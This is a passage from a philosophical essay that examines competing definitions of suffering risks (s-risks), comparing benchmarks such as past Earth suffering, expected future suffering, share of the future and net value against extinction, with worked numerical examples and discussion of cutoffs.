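With a cutoff of one twentieth, E₁ starts as an s-risk on all four readings and ends as an s-risk on none, though it is as likely and as bad as before. A pessimist may therefore recognise fewer s-risks than an optimist. Two researchers who disagree only about E₂ will also disagree about whether E₁ is an s-risk, and the one more worried about the future will say it isn't.

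Conversely, if someone makes E₂ impossible, F falls to 10²⁹ and S/F for E₁ rises to 10, the highest value possible for an event with probability 0.1. As people dealt with the larger risks, more and more of the smaller ones would count as suffering risks. Gloor's joint test limits this, because the largest remaining risk would eventually be too small to exceed the suffering in Earth's past.

A defender of the definition can say that what counts as a priority should depend on what we currently believe, and so should the terms we use to set priorities. A disease can stop being the "leading cause of death" when a new epidemic arrives, even if it kills as many people as it did the year before, and nobody thinks this makes the phrase defective. If E₂ turns out to account for a thousand times as much expected suffering as E₁, people who want to reduce suffering should probably look at E₂ first.

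This seems right for comparing sources of suffering, but it isn't enough to decide what to work on. Lowering the probability of E₁ by one percentage point prevents 10²⁸ units in expectation, whatever we believe about E₂. Suppose a year of work could achieve that, while a year spent on E₂ would lower its probability by only a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, which prevents 10²⁶. Work on E₁ then prevents a hundred times as much suffering in expectation, although E₁ no longer counts as an s-risk. Gloor claims only that s-risks are priorities if we can do something about them, but a reader could easily take the label to mean that everything else can wait.

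It also matters whose beliefs go into F. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) similarly asks whether to define existential catastrophes by how things turn out or by the prospects beforehand, and what kind of probabilities a definition should use. Gloor's phrase "our current expectation" of future suffering leaves open who "we" are. If each person uses their own degrees of belief, two people can disagree about whether something is an s-risk without either being mistaken. If F uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports, one of them is wrong, and E₁ can become an s-risk because of new evidence about E₂ but not because someone's mood changes.

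### Very unlikely events

A reader of Gloor's explanation of the joint test pointed out that tractability isn't the only assumption it needs. Someone could care mainly about suffering and the long-term future, and think s-risks are tractable, but also think they are so unlikely that the suffering of animals today comes first. This would be especially natural for someone who is risk-averse and doesn't just maximise expected value. The reader thought such a person would probably be very wrong about the facts, and only wanted to confirm that the definition includes no claim about likelihood.

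Gloor replied that this was "probably the best way to think of it". He added that the definition arguably tracks probabilities implicitly, because we have to compare sources by their probability times their magnitude and severity. He also admitted that the definition isn't rigorous enough to survive much scrutiny, though he finds it useful as a "pointer".

The reader's objection succeeds against the difference reading. If an event has a probability of 10⁻¹² and would add a million times B, S/F is about a million, but the event accounts for only a millionth of F. If the event and a source that makes up a thousandth of F were equally easy to remove, someone who maximises expected value would gain a thousand times more by removing the source. A large S alone therefore doesn't make the unlikely event a top priority.

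On the share reading, an event that accounts for a tenth of F accounts for a lot of expected suffering even compared with farming, because F includes the animals who will suffer next year if we have some control over their treatment. Anyone who accepts expected values and could remove the same fraction of either source with equal effort should choose the one with the larger share. A risk-averse person who thinks a tiny chance of an enormous harm is less bad than its expected value suggests would still disagree, because the share reading weighs harms by expected value.

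Defining s-risks relative to expected suffering also affects the usual case for working on them. DiGiovanni lists three premises behind that case, one of which is that the most effective way to reduce expected intense suffering is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. If s-risks are defined only by a severity cutoff, this premise is a substantial claim about the world, and it could be false if the worst outcomes are improbable enough. If an s-risk must also account for a large share of expected suffering, part of the premise becomes true by definition. The argument is no easier to make, however, because it still has to show that such risks exist and that someone can reduce them.

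### Splitting an event into smaller ones

Whether something counts as a suffering risk also depends on how finely we divide events, a problem that published discussions of the definition don't seem to address. The Earth-history definition has a version of this problem too, as with the thousand colonies that each add a hundredth of H. The problem is worse when we compare suffering with F on the share reading, because we can then divide the probability as well as the suffering.

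If B is 10³⁰ and a catastrophe with a probability of 0.01 would add 10³³ units, then F is 1.1 × 10³¹, S/F is about 91, and the catastrophe accounts for about 91 per cent of F. Suppose it could happen in a thousand mutually exclusive ways, such as different regimes coming to power or different technologies causing the harm, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and each adding the full 10³³ units. Each way accounts for less than a tenth of a per cent of F, so none would be significant on the share reading, although together they still account for about 91 per cent. S/F for each is still about 91, so all thousand are s-risks on the difference reading.

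Under every reading, a catastrophe can fail to count as a suffering risk if we divide the harm itself into smaller events. Suppose the catastrophe would take place on a million planets, and we call the suffering on each planet a separate event. Each event adds 10²⁷ units, which is about a ten-thousandth of F, or a thousandth of the original B. S is then too small, whatever the probability.

This matters because the case for worrying about s-risks depends on adding up many unlikely scenarios. The Center's essay argues that even if every specific scenario with astronomical suffering is improbable, the chance that at least one of them occurs may be fairly high. It cites research by Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) on the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone. Daniel likewise told his audience that no future we can now imagine is likely to happen exactly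 as imagined. On the share reading, someone could therefore agree with the essay and Daniel about the danger, yet examine every precisely described scenario and find that none is an s-risk.

One remedy is to apply the test to broad classes, such as all the ways in which space colonisation could produce miserable minds. The share reading then gives sensible answers, but only if people agree on the classes. A broad enough class, such as "something bad happens", will account for all of F, so anyone who wants a particular cause to count as an s-risk can always widen its class until it does.

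The version that the fund manager suggested in 2018 does better here because it sorts whole futures by how much suffering they contain. We could choose the highest amount x such that futures with at least x units account for more than half of F. In the example of 100 futures, x is a thousand units. If we split one of the three terrible futures into ten variants, they all still qualify, since each contains a thousand units. Suffering on different planets is also added together. However, the definition no longer picks out events directly. If a dictator comes to power in one of the terrible futures and adds 1 per cent to its suffering, his rise would be part of an s-risk, but we would need another rule to decide whether it was an s-risk itself.

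## Measuring against the size or overall value of the future

H and F are both amounts of suffering, so the first two definitions take no account of happiness. The other two do, because the future-size definition depends on suffering's share of the whole future and the net-value definition depends on whether that future is good or bad overall. The last two differ, though they are easy to confuse. If a tenth of all future lives were miserable and the rest were good, suffering's share would be large, but most people would still prefer that future to extinction.

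The future-size definition is based on DiGiovanni's phrase "the long-term future as a whole". A footnote in the same guide gives expected action-relevant suffering as the benchmark, so DiGiovanni may have meant the phrase as a loose paraphrase of that. Taken literally, the phrase can change whether something counts as an s-risk. Suppose we confidently expect a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, and a single industry is responsible for all the unhappy ones. The industry accounts for practically all of the expected suffering (F), but its victims are only a ten-billionth of the population.

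### Suffering as a share of the future

Measuring suffering as a share of the total has the advantage of not depending on scale. A billion copies of Earth contain the same proportion of suffering as one Earth, so a civilisation doesn't meet the threshold merely by settling more planets. A galaxy of people with comfortable lives and occasional headaches would not count as an s-risk, however large its population.

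The same feature creates a problem when the future is small. If ten thousand people survived a nuclear war and lived in misery until the last of them died, nearly all of the future would be suffering, although the total would be smaller than in many famines. To exclude this case, the definition also needs a minimum amount of suffering, like the one in Gloor's joint test.

It is also unclear which unit the share should be measured in. A head count treats a human, a hen and a simple digital mind alike. DiGiovanni mentions the intensity of an experience and the energy the brain uses as two units that don't presuppose a moral view. The choice of unit can change the share a lot. If a quarter of all minds suffer, but each uses a tenth as much energy as a happy mind, suffering makes up 25 per cent of the future by head count and about 3 per cent by energy.

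The share of suffering also depends on whose future is measured. Greaves faces a similar problem with existential catastrophes. She rejects measuring the loss as a proportion of all the value in the universe, because the extinction of Earth-originating life should still count even if an unrelated alien civilisation flourished elsewhere. The share of suffering likewise has to be a share of what Earth-originating life can influence, the same restriction that F needs.

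DiGiovanni doesn't say what fraction counts as a large share. Greaves defines existential catastrophes by the fraction of the future's value that they destroy. She thinks a threshold of 90 per cent or 50 per cent would be reasonable and that some arbitrariness is unavoidable. For suffering risks, requiring half the future to be suffering seems too strict, because it would exclude a universe that was one quarter misery. A threshold of a tenth would include that universe, but it is hard to see why the threshold should be a tenth rather than a twentieth.

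### When extinction would be preferable

The net-value definition at least has a reason for its cutoff. Someone on a forum for effective altruists asked what to call the factory farming of aliens if the suffering was worth worrying about but not astronomical. A researcher who had worked on s-risks replied that they generally kept the term for suffering that is astronomical in scale and enough to make the value of the future negative. The farms would become an s-risk once the aliens' suffering outweighed the positive value of other future beings' lives. The researcher agreed that humanity's extinction would then be preferable and thought this was a natural cutoff, but said that risks just below it deserve the same treatment.

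The case for this cutoff is that what we should want depends on whether the future is better than nothing, whereas nobody would respond differently to an event because it added 101 times H instead of 99 times H. In the talk, Daniel gives the toy example of a superintelligent AI that is certain to shut down after a thousand years. The shutdown would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, but it would prevent a long-lasting s-risk. To decide whether to welcome it, we would need to know whether the years after it would have been worth having.

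In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor give a similar rule, that preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate. Their rule applies to the average over all possible futures, whereas an s-risk concerns particular ones. They note that most expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 1,000 units and a 99 per cent chance of one worth −1. The expected value is about +9, so it is worth keeping humanity alive, even though 99 futures in 100 are worse than nothing. Someone could therefore expect an s-risk, in the net-value sense, to occur and still work to prevent extinction.

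A future can also be negative without being worse than extinction, because our extinction may not leave an empty universe. In Tomasik's example, humane colonists cause 0.5 units of suffering but keep out aliens who would have caused 0.6 in expectation. If nobody is happy in either case, the colonists' future is negative but still better than our extinction. Greaves avoids the problem by measuring the value of humanity's future as what we would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, which makes the colonists' future slightly positive. Greaves's measure seems better for defining s-risks, since the argument for the cutoff was about extinction.

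The date of the extinction matters too. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. There are more of them than the expected number of people from 2200 onwards, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. That future as a whole could easily be negative, and it would have been better if humanity had ended before the sadist began. But in 2201 nobody would have reason to want extinction. Greaves uses the case to ask whether an existential catastrophe should have to be permanent. Requiring permanence in a definition of s-risks would be strange, because it would exclude possibly the largest amount of suffering in history if that suffering ended.

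A more serious difficulty is that whether an event qualifies depends on how much other happiness and suffering the future contains. Suppose the future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 999 of suffering from other causes, and an event adds two more units of suffering. The future becomes negative, so the event qualifies if two units count as astronomical. Now suppose another event adds 900 units of suffering to a future with 1,000 units of happiness and no other suffering. That future stays positive, so the event doesn't qualify, although it is 450 times as bad.

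### Ten billion to one and three to one

How much the net-value definition differs from the others depends on the exchange rate r, the number of happy lives needed to outweigh one unhappy life. If there are R happy beings for each unhappy being that an event creates, the unhappy beings cancel a fraction r/R of the happy beings' value. The future's net value is negative if r is greater than R.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of 10²⁵ unhappy and 10³⁵ happy beings, R is ten billion. Daniel's universe, one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, has an R of three (if both parts are equally densely populated and the event adds the suffering). We can compare both cases with existential catastrophes if we assume that the happy beings make up the future we would otherwise expect and that extinction would leave nothing. The table gives the exchange rate that r must exceed for each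 verdict.

| Verdict | 10²⁵ unhappy, 10³⁵ happy | One quarter suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, if that means losing over 50% of the value | 5 billion | 1.5 |
| Existential catastrophe, if that means losing over 90% of the value | 9 billion | 2.7 |
| Future worse than extinction | 10 billion | 3 |

Ten billion is a very demanding rate, since everyone alive today would have to be happy for about 15 months to outweigh one person's unhappy year. Only someone who required even more happiness than this would consider the future negative. So Althaus and Gloor can reasonably call their example an s-risk but not an existential risk. In a footnote they allow that it is an existential risk in a "rather weak sense", because the future would be better still if the unhappy beings were happy too. At a rate of one to one, this would raise the future's value by two parts in ten billion.

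Daniel's universe is much harder to classify. At one to one, the suffering cancels a third of the happiness, which isn't enough for an existential catastrophe at either cutoff. At a rate of three it cancels all of the happiness, and that rate is hardly extreme. If the suffering is torture, someone who would accept a minute of it in return for two weeks of good life has a rate of about 20,000. At that rate Daniel's universe is far worse than extinction, while in the universe with 10²⁵ unhappy beings, the suffering cancels only about two millionths of the happiness. Most of the disagreement about the net-value definition will therefore concern mixed futures like Daniel's.

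Under the net-value definition, the 10²⁵ case is neither an s-risk nor an existential risk at ordinary exchange rates, but it is both at rates above ten billion. Under this definition, if the future was going to be good, any s-risk is also an existential risk, because making the future negative destroys all of its value. LessWrong's wiki classes s-risks as existential risks because they curtail our potential. That would follow from the net-value definition, but the wiki defines s-risks by comparison with Earth's past suffering, so a future could contain an s-risk and still fulfil most of its potential.

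A single exchange rate also leaves out several views about creating new beings. DiGiovanni describes the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone whose life contains more happiness. On this view, if all 10³⁵ happy beings are new, they add no value, and one miserable life makes the overall value of the future negative.

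Other people think that extra happy lives matter less and less as their number grows, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the one before. Suppose the value of n happy lives is the square root of n and each unhappy life counts as −1. Ten happy lives are then worth about 3.2, which outweighs one unhappy life. If both groups become a million times larger, the happy lives are worth about 3,200 and the unhappy ones count as −1,000,000. In the example with 10²⁵ unhappy beings, the suffering would outweigh the happiness by a factor of about thirty million. On this view, a civilisation can become worse than nothing just by growing, even if the share of unhappy people stays the same.

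### Happiness that hides suffering

This is a problem for anyone who wants people with different moral views to agree on which risks are s-risks. Greaves points out that, depending on the definition, such people may agree about which events qualify but disagree about how bad they are, or the reverse. She doesn't think either is clearly better for discussion. Under the net-value definition, a classical utilitarian and someone who prioritizes suffering agree that every s-risk is worse than extinction, but disagree about which risks are s-risks.

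The future-size definition also faces the dispute, unless it counts individuals or uses some neutral unit such as energy. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put the ratio of expected future happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. They consider this far too high, and add that such ratios are meaningless without a specified exchange rate, because deciding how much happiness equals a given amount of suffering requires a judgement. In their own discussion, they treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as roughly equal in size.

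A stronger objection is that both definitions let happiness in one place cancel an s-risk in another. For example, a dictator might keep 10³⁰ prisoners in constant pain in a future with few other inhabitants, which is an s-risk on any of the definitions. If a civilisation in a distant galaxy then creates 10⁴⁵ happy people who never learn that the prisoners exist, suffering becomes a negligible share of the future, and on most exchange rates between happiness and suffering the future is good overall. The imprisonment no longer counts as an s-risk, even though the prisoners are no better off.

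One reader proposed something like this in a comment under the Foundational Research Institute's version of Daniel's talk. He suggested that a benevolent AI could solve all s-risks by creating so many copies of him in paradise that they outweighed his other copies. This might well work on the future-size definition, but it would not help the copies who were suffering.

A defender of the net-value definition can answer that people can still care about the prisoners. The claim is only that a future with 10⁴⁵ happy people and 10³⁰ prisoners is worth having and should not share a name with a universe of torture. If suffering is measured against Earth's past, or against F when nothing worse is likely, an ordinary successful galaxy counts as an s-risk. Anyone who finds that absurd has some reason to include happiness in the definition.

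This answer works better for net value than for share. The happy people clearly matter when choosing between survival and extinction. But when deciding which suffering to prevent, the size of the rest of the population seems irrelevant. Freeing the prisoners would do as much good after the new galaxy fills up as before.

The risk of hiding suffering also depends on how good we expect the future to be. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the better futures to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The example with 10²⁵ unhappy beings is like an Omelas with ten billion happy citizens and one miserable child. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* calls the comparison too charitable to space colonisation, because the expected ratio of suffering to happiness is far higher than in the story and suffering has a real chance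 of exceeding happiness. If so, many of the futures that people worry about would pass the net-value test anyway.

### Hyperexistential risk

Other writers have drawn the line at extinction under a different name. Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, defines a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death". He is concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, and he counts any such system whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. (The paperclips stand for any worthless thing that an AI might make if it had the wrong goal.)

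A future containing only paperclips is a more precise standard for comparison than extinction, because it rules out alien colonists and surviving wildlife. For this comparison, it must also contain no minds. Daniel points out that an AI devoted to making paperclips might run simulations containing sentient beings to improve its production methods or to estimate the chance of meeting aliens. It might also create sentient worker programs that learn from suffering, as we learn from touching a hot plate. That outcome would be worse than paperclips alone, and therefore hyperexistential.

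Yudkowsky wants the category because he thinks these outcomes call for special precautions. He argues that most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill us, while a fate worse than death requires it to single out specific, very bad states of the world. If an AI contained an exact representation of human values, reversing one sign could make it pursue the opposite of everything we want. Because few possible AI designs would seek such states, designers can try to stay well away from them, even if the probability is already tiny.

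His definition covers more than this argument does. For example, an AI could run suffering worker programs out of indifference, without needing to single out bad states, and Daniel thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what should worry us. The definition also has no minimum size, so it includes a universe of paperclips with one tortured mind, which is worse than a universe of paperclips alone. LessWrong's wiki avoids this by adding "on an astronomical scale" to "fates worse than death".

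They left open whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk. Someone might think it worse than death for all of humanity to become contented slaves, though nobody would be suffering. Their view on whether every s-risk is hyperexistential changed. When their example was still a universe of mild unhappiness, they said clearly that not all s-risks are hyperexistential, because that universe would very likely not be a fate worse than death. In the current version, from April 2021, the example involves severe suffering, the definition includes "intense", and they say that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential.

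The earlier verdict is less obvious than it looks, because it depends on what else the minds' lives contain. A mildly unhappy person usually wants to go on living, often because of friends, work or hopes for something better. If the minds in the example have lives like that, it is natural to think they are better off alive. But if they have only mildly unhappy experiences, with no pleasure or anything else of value, each life is slightly worse than nothing, and so is the universe if we simply add up the value of the lives. If 10³⁵ minds each have a life worth −0.1, the total is −10³⁴, the same as for 10³³ minds with lives worth −10. A totalist would prefer the paperclips in both cases.

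Many people will refuse to add up mild unhappiness in this way. Some hold that unbearable suffering has lexical priority, which means that any amount of it is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. One essay in Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) discusses the range of possible views of this kind. On such a view, the 10³³ minds are incomparably worse off, though the mildly unhappy universe may still be worse than an empty one.

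### What a severity condition adds

The wiki's definition requires intense suffering, so it excludes the universe of mild unhappiness, however large. That universe can still pass all the size tests, because its total suffering is enormous, suffering makes up its whole future, and its net value on a simple sum is negative. Someone who thinks it is worse than extinction has to either accept that something other than an s-risk can be worse than extinction or drop the intensity condition.

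An s-risk isn't necessarily hyperexistential, even if the suffering is severe. If all 10²⁵ unhappy beings in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example are in agony, their suffering meets the wiki's current definition of an s-risk, provided it vastly exceeds all past suffering on Earth. Yet on most exchange rates between happiness and suffering, that future is still much better than one filled with paperclips. The editors could conclude that all s-risks are hyperexistential only if the definition also required suffering to make up a large part of the future.

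The condition does ensure that somebody's life goes very badly. A vast total of mild suffering can be spread across lives that nobody would regret having. If the victims are in agony, at least some of them have a complaint that doesn't depend on adding their suffering to anyone else's. This fits a view DiGiovanni mentions, that we should avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for beings who get no compensating benefits, whatever we think about the value of populations.

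Compensation also raises the question of whether the condition applies to moments or to lives. Imagine 10³⁵ people who each have one agonising kidney stone, lasting an hour, in an otherwise happy life. Together they endure about 10³¹ years of agony. If severe moments are enough to meet the condition, this is a vast amount of severe suffering. If the condition requires lives that are worse than no life, nobody meets it. DiGiovanni illustrates exchange rates with one person who would accept an extra kidney stone in return for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love, and another who would refuse. In the imagined case, the people who have the kidney stones also have the happiness, and most of them would presumably be glad to be alive. The prisoners get none of the happiness of the people in the next galaxy. A condition on lives reflects that difference without needing an exchange rate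 between one person's happiness and another's suffering, although it still has to weigh good against bad within a single life.

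## Doing without a sharp cutoff

Whichever benchmark a definition uses, it must also specify how much suffering counts as an s-risk, and nobody has given a good reason for choosing a hundred times H over fifty, or a tenth of the future over a twentieth. Perhaps no such reason exists, because suffering is a matter of degree. The researcher who answered the forum question about alien factory farms took this view. A sharp discontinuity separates existential risks from merely catastrophic ones, the researcher wrote, because beyond a certain severity we can never recover. S-risks have no such discontinuity, so a risk just under the threshold should get the same treatment as one just over it.

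Suppose the cutoff for an s-risk is 10²⁴ units of suffering. One risk has a 1 in 500 chance of adding 9 × 10²³ units, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1.1 × 10²⁴. Only the second is an s-risk, but the first accounts for more expected suffering, 1.8 × 10²¹ units against 1.1 × 10²¹.

The same researcher favoured the net-value bar. If the future is close to this bar, a mistake about which side we are on matters very little, because such a future has almost no net value, positive or negative. This holds even though something may seem to change at the bar, since we should want humanity to survive on one side of it but not on the other.

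### Points of no return

The contrast with existential risk may be less sharp than the researcher assumed. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, argues that the value of the future also varies by degrees. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously. Forethought thinks it probably does. For instance, if different groups divided up space, the value of the future would depend on how much territory went to groups with good values.

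A loss can also be permanent without being drastic. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 1 per cent chance that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger but make civilisation permanently 5 per cent less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without it. The 5 per cent loss is still too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

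Suffering can also become permanent. DiGiovanni describes "persistent states", which the world would not leave for a very long time, if ever, and some of which might be much more prone to s-risks than others. Entering one would be a point of no return, but it wouldn't supply a cutoff for size. A regime could lock in a modest amount of suffering for good, while Greaves's sadist causes an astronomical amount that ends within a century.

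Forethought proposes "grand challenges" as a broader category than existential risk. These are events where our decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. This is also a cutoff, but presumably nobody thinks anything special happens at 0.1 per cent.

### A name for what falls below the bar

The person who asked about alien farms was mainly complaining about vocabulary. Someone writing about a meteor can call the risk "catastrophic" if they expect widespread destruction and "existential" if they expect extinction, but writers on suffering have no such pair of terms. The words "suffering risk" don't imply an astronomical amount, and if the term is defined to require one, suffering that is merely very large has no name. The researcher suggested "catastrophic suffering risk" for this smaller category. The questioner found this odd and had a point, since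 a newcomer would expect a catastrophic suffering risk to be worse than a plain one.

The phrase "global catastrophic risk" has survived for years without a precise boundary. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, begin by admitting that the term "lacks a sharp definition". They use it loosely for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and then give some rough figures. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not count. A flu pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would. Between those points they leave the definition vague, and they see no need for a precise cutoff "at this stage". (Both pairs of figures work out at a million dollars per death, so the two scales at least agree with each other.)

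That leaves a vague band in which the largest catastrophe is a thousand times the size of the smallest, but the category is useful whether or not it includes a disaster with a million deaths. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war would all throw soot and other fine particles into the atmosphere and change the climate, so it makes sense to study them together. Bostrom and Cirkovic add that people who look at one danger at a time may fixate on whichever has caught the public's imagination, or adopt a precaution that creates a new danger elsewhere.

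Later writers have made the definition sharper than it was in the book. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gave the upper figures as the definition. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, described the whole vague band as the range for a minimum threshold. Their dollar figures are a tenth of those in the book, but this error doesn't affect their argument. They also cite a definition by Atkinson that requires the death of a quarter of humanity, which today would be about two billion people, 200 times the book's upper figure for deaths.

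Baum and Barrett consider all these thresholds arbitrary. They warn against dismissing smaller catastrophes, because even a proportionately small loss becomes enormous if it lasts. They find it more meaningful to define a global catastrophe as one that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and pushes it into a significantly worse state. That threshold would mark a real change in how the world works. It is hard to think of an equivalent for suffering, because a total can keep rising without reaching a point where something breaks.

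A vague boundary is also more awkward for "s-risk" than for "global catastrophic risk". Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks, so writers who need a stricter term have one. People who write about suffering use "s-risk" as the stricter term, but its boundary is just as vague as that of "global catastrophic risk".

### What people use a cutoff for

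To state its aim, an organisation needs a term that clearly includes a galaxy of tortured uploaded minds and excludes a local famine. The exact boundary matters only when somebody applies for funding to work on a risk close to it. Even then, the funders would learn more from the application than from the definition.

Forecasting is more demanding. A probability means little without a threshold, so anyone who asks for a forecast has to specify an amount of suffering. They can ask about several amounts, though, without claiming that any of them marks the beginning of s-risks.

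Many people also use the cutoff to direct attention to the worst cases. DiGiovanni defends this focus with a model of the future in which a fairly small set of factors accounts for a large fraction of expected suffering, and people alive now can influence those factors to some extent. In addition, moving the future from the worst outcomes to the median one would prevent many times more suffering than moving it from the median to no suffering at all.

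DiGiovanni compares someone who rejects the first claim to a person promoting mental health who finds that most illnesses have no common cause and may have to treat each one separately. Someone who rejects the second claim would have more reason to work on present suffering, for which we have much more direct evidence. DiGiovanni replies that future people may well eliminate familiar kinds of suffering, such as congenital disease and poverty, without our help. Even if they don't, the universe seems to contain very little suffering compared with what it could contain. Gloor's claim that s-risks are priorities for people mainly concerned with suffering relies on a similar view of the future.

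### Two distributions

The effect of dropping the cutoff depends on how probable the worst outcomes are, as two invented distributions show. In both, the cutoff is 10²⁴ units of suffering, and the future contains either a negligible amount, 10²², 10²⁶ or 10³² units. The median is 10²² units.

| Suffering | Probability, case A | Expected suffering, case A | Probability, case B | Expected suffering, case B |
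|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.5 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.5 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁶ | 0.05 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10²¹ |
| 10³² | 0.001 | 10²⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 10²⁰ |
| Total | 0.551 | about 10²⁹ | about 0.5 | 6.1 × 10²¹ |
| Share below the cutoff | | 1 part in 20 million | | 82% |

In case A, someone who ignored everything below the cutoff would miss almost none of the expected suffering. Raising the cutoff ten-thousandfold, to 10²⁸, would exclude only another 0.005 per cent of it. But the probability of an s-risk would fall from 5.1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so a forecaster who reports only that probability could seem fifty times more optimistic even though their beliefs had not changed.

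In case B, the outcomes above the cutoff are just as bad as in case A, but they are so improbable that most of the expected suffering lies below it. Anyone who used "s-risk" to decide where to look would therefore miss most of the expected suffering. Reducing the chance of the 10²² outcome from 50 to 39 per cent would reduce expected suffering as much as making both larger outcomes impossible.

People who multiply each amount by its probability don't need a cutoff in either case. A cutoff matters only to people who use it as a shortcut, which works in case A but fails in case B.

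Nobody can be certain which case we are in, and case A can dominate expected suffering even if it is very unlikely. Suppose someone gives case A a one-in-a-million chance of being right and otherwise believes case B. Case A still contributes 10²³ units to the total suffering they should expect, about sixteen times as much as case B, so about 95 per cent of that total lies above the cutoff. Defenders of the focus on worst cases will welcome this result. Others will see it as a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous stake outweighs everything else, and will doubt that such a small probability should decide what anyone works on.

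A wager like this need not favour any particular scenario. Baumann notes in a footnote to *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) that people usually make such wagers about specific ways the future could go very badly and overlook ways nobody has thought of. Someone can therefore accept that the worst outcomes dominate and still prefer measures that help in many scenarios.

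### How unequal the possible futures are

Baumann also tries to estimate what share of expected suffering comes from the worst outcomes. He imagines the states that civilisation might settle into and asks how much suffering we should expect from each. He doesn't compare final totals, which might look very unequal simply because we don't know how large the universe is.

He suggests several tests for whether extreme outcomes dominate, with thresholds he says are arbitrary. Extreme outcomes might count as dominant if the worst 1 per cent of outcomes contain over half of expected suffering, if the worst 5 per cent contain over 80 per cent, or if the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.75.

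Baumann thinks that the amount of future suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful groups cooperate and what they value. The amount would then have a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, determines how unequal the outcomes are.

| σ | Suffering at the edge of the worst 1%, relative to the median | Gini coefficient | Share in the worst 1% | Share in the worst 5% |
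|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 105 times | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 1,070 times | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |

A distribution with σ = 1 fails all three tests, one with σ = 2 passes only the Gini test, and one with σ = 3 passes all three, so whether the worst outcomes dominate is a matter of degree.

Baumann isn't sure that the outcomes span more than about six powers of ten. If six powers of ten separated the mildest 1 per cent from the worst 1 per cent, σ would be about 3 and the worst outcomes would dominate. His conclusion is more cautious because he also looks at how people treat other dangers. War deaths are concentrated in the largest wars, so it is at least plausible to focus on preventing those. Police forces, however, spend a large part of their resources on the worst crimes, but far from all. He recommends a similar split for future suffering, with a significant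 fraction of resources for the worst cases and the rest for other outcomes.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding adds that even a very unequal distribution may not point to just a few scenarios. In one standard collection of American English, only 135 words, 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary, account for half of the text. If future suffering were as concentrated, with 135 sources accounting for half of it, working on all 135 would still not be a narrow focus. Vinding thinks the more obvious lesson is that the smallest sources can largely be ignored, just as an efficient tax collector with limited resources could largely ignore the poorer 60 per cent of Americans, who held less than 5 per cent of the country's wealth in 2007.

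This suggests using a cutoff only as a rough floor, below which people need not look closely. It would still have to account for probability, because in case B a floor of 10²⁴ would exclude the outcome that matters most.

### Suffering that humanity might prevent

A cutoff for the suffering that humanity causes leaves out the suffering that humanity might prevent. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (2021), Vinding and Baumann rank possible futures by human civilisation's effect on total suffering. The ranking runs from futures where humanity causes a vast amount to futures where it prevents a vast amount, mainly by settling regions of space where alien civilisations would have caused s-risks. Vinding and Baumann expect the harmful end to be somewhat larger, but how much larger depends on whether we will have the reachable part of the universe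 to ourselves.

Vinding and Baumann quote Lukas Finnveden, who uses the self-indication assumption, which is roughly the idea that our existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers like us. On that assumption, he expects other civilisations to have colonised 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time we arrive. Without us, they would eventually take 70 per cent of the rest, leaving only 1.5 per cent of the reachable universe empty. Our main effect would therefore be to replace other civilisations, for better or worse. Vinding and Baumann call these assumptions speculative.

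One proposal is to concentrate on both ends of the distribution of outcomes, perhaps the highest and lowest 15 per cent. Because this cutoff is by rank, it requires no figure such as 10²⁴ and no agreed unit of suffering. But some outcomes will always be in the worst 15 per cent, even if every possible future is mild, so rank alone can't show that a risk is large.

The same work can reduce some s-risks and increase others. Reducing the risk of human extinction makes humanity more likely to prevent s-risks from alien civilisations, but also more likely to cause its own. Vinding and Baumann think that improving human values and cooperation would help reduce both kinds of s-risk.

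## How large the benchmarks are in numbers

Nobody seems to have measured H or F, and there is no agreed unit for suffering. The nearest substitute for H is a count of lives, and the most convenient unit is the being-year, which is one creature alive for one year. A plain head count would count an insect that lives for a few weeks the same as a person who lives for decades.

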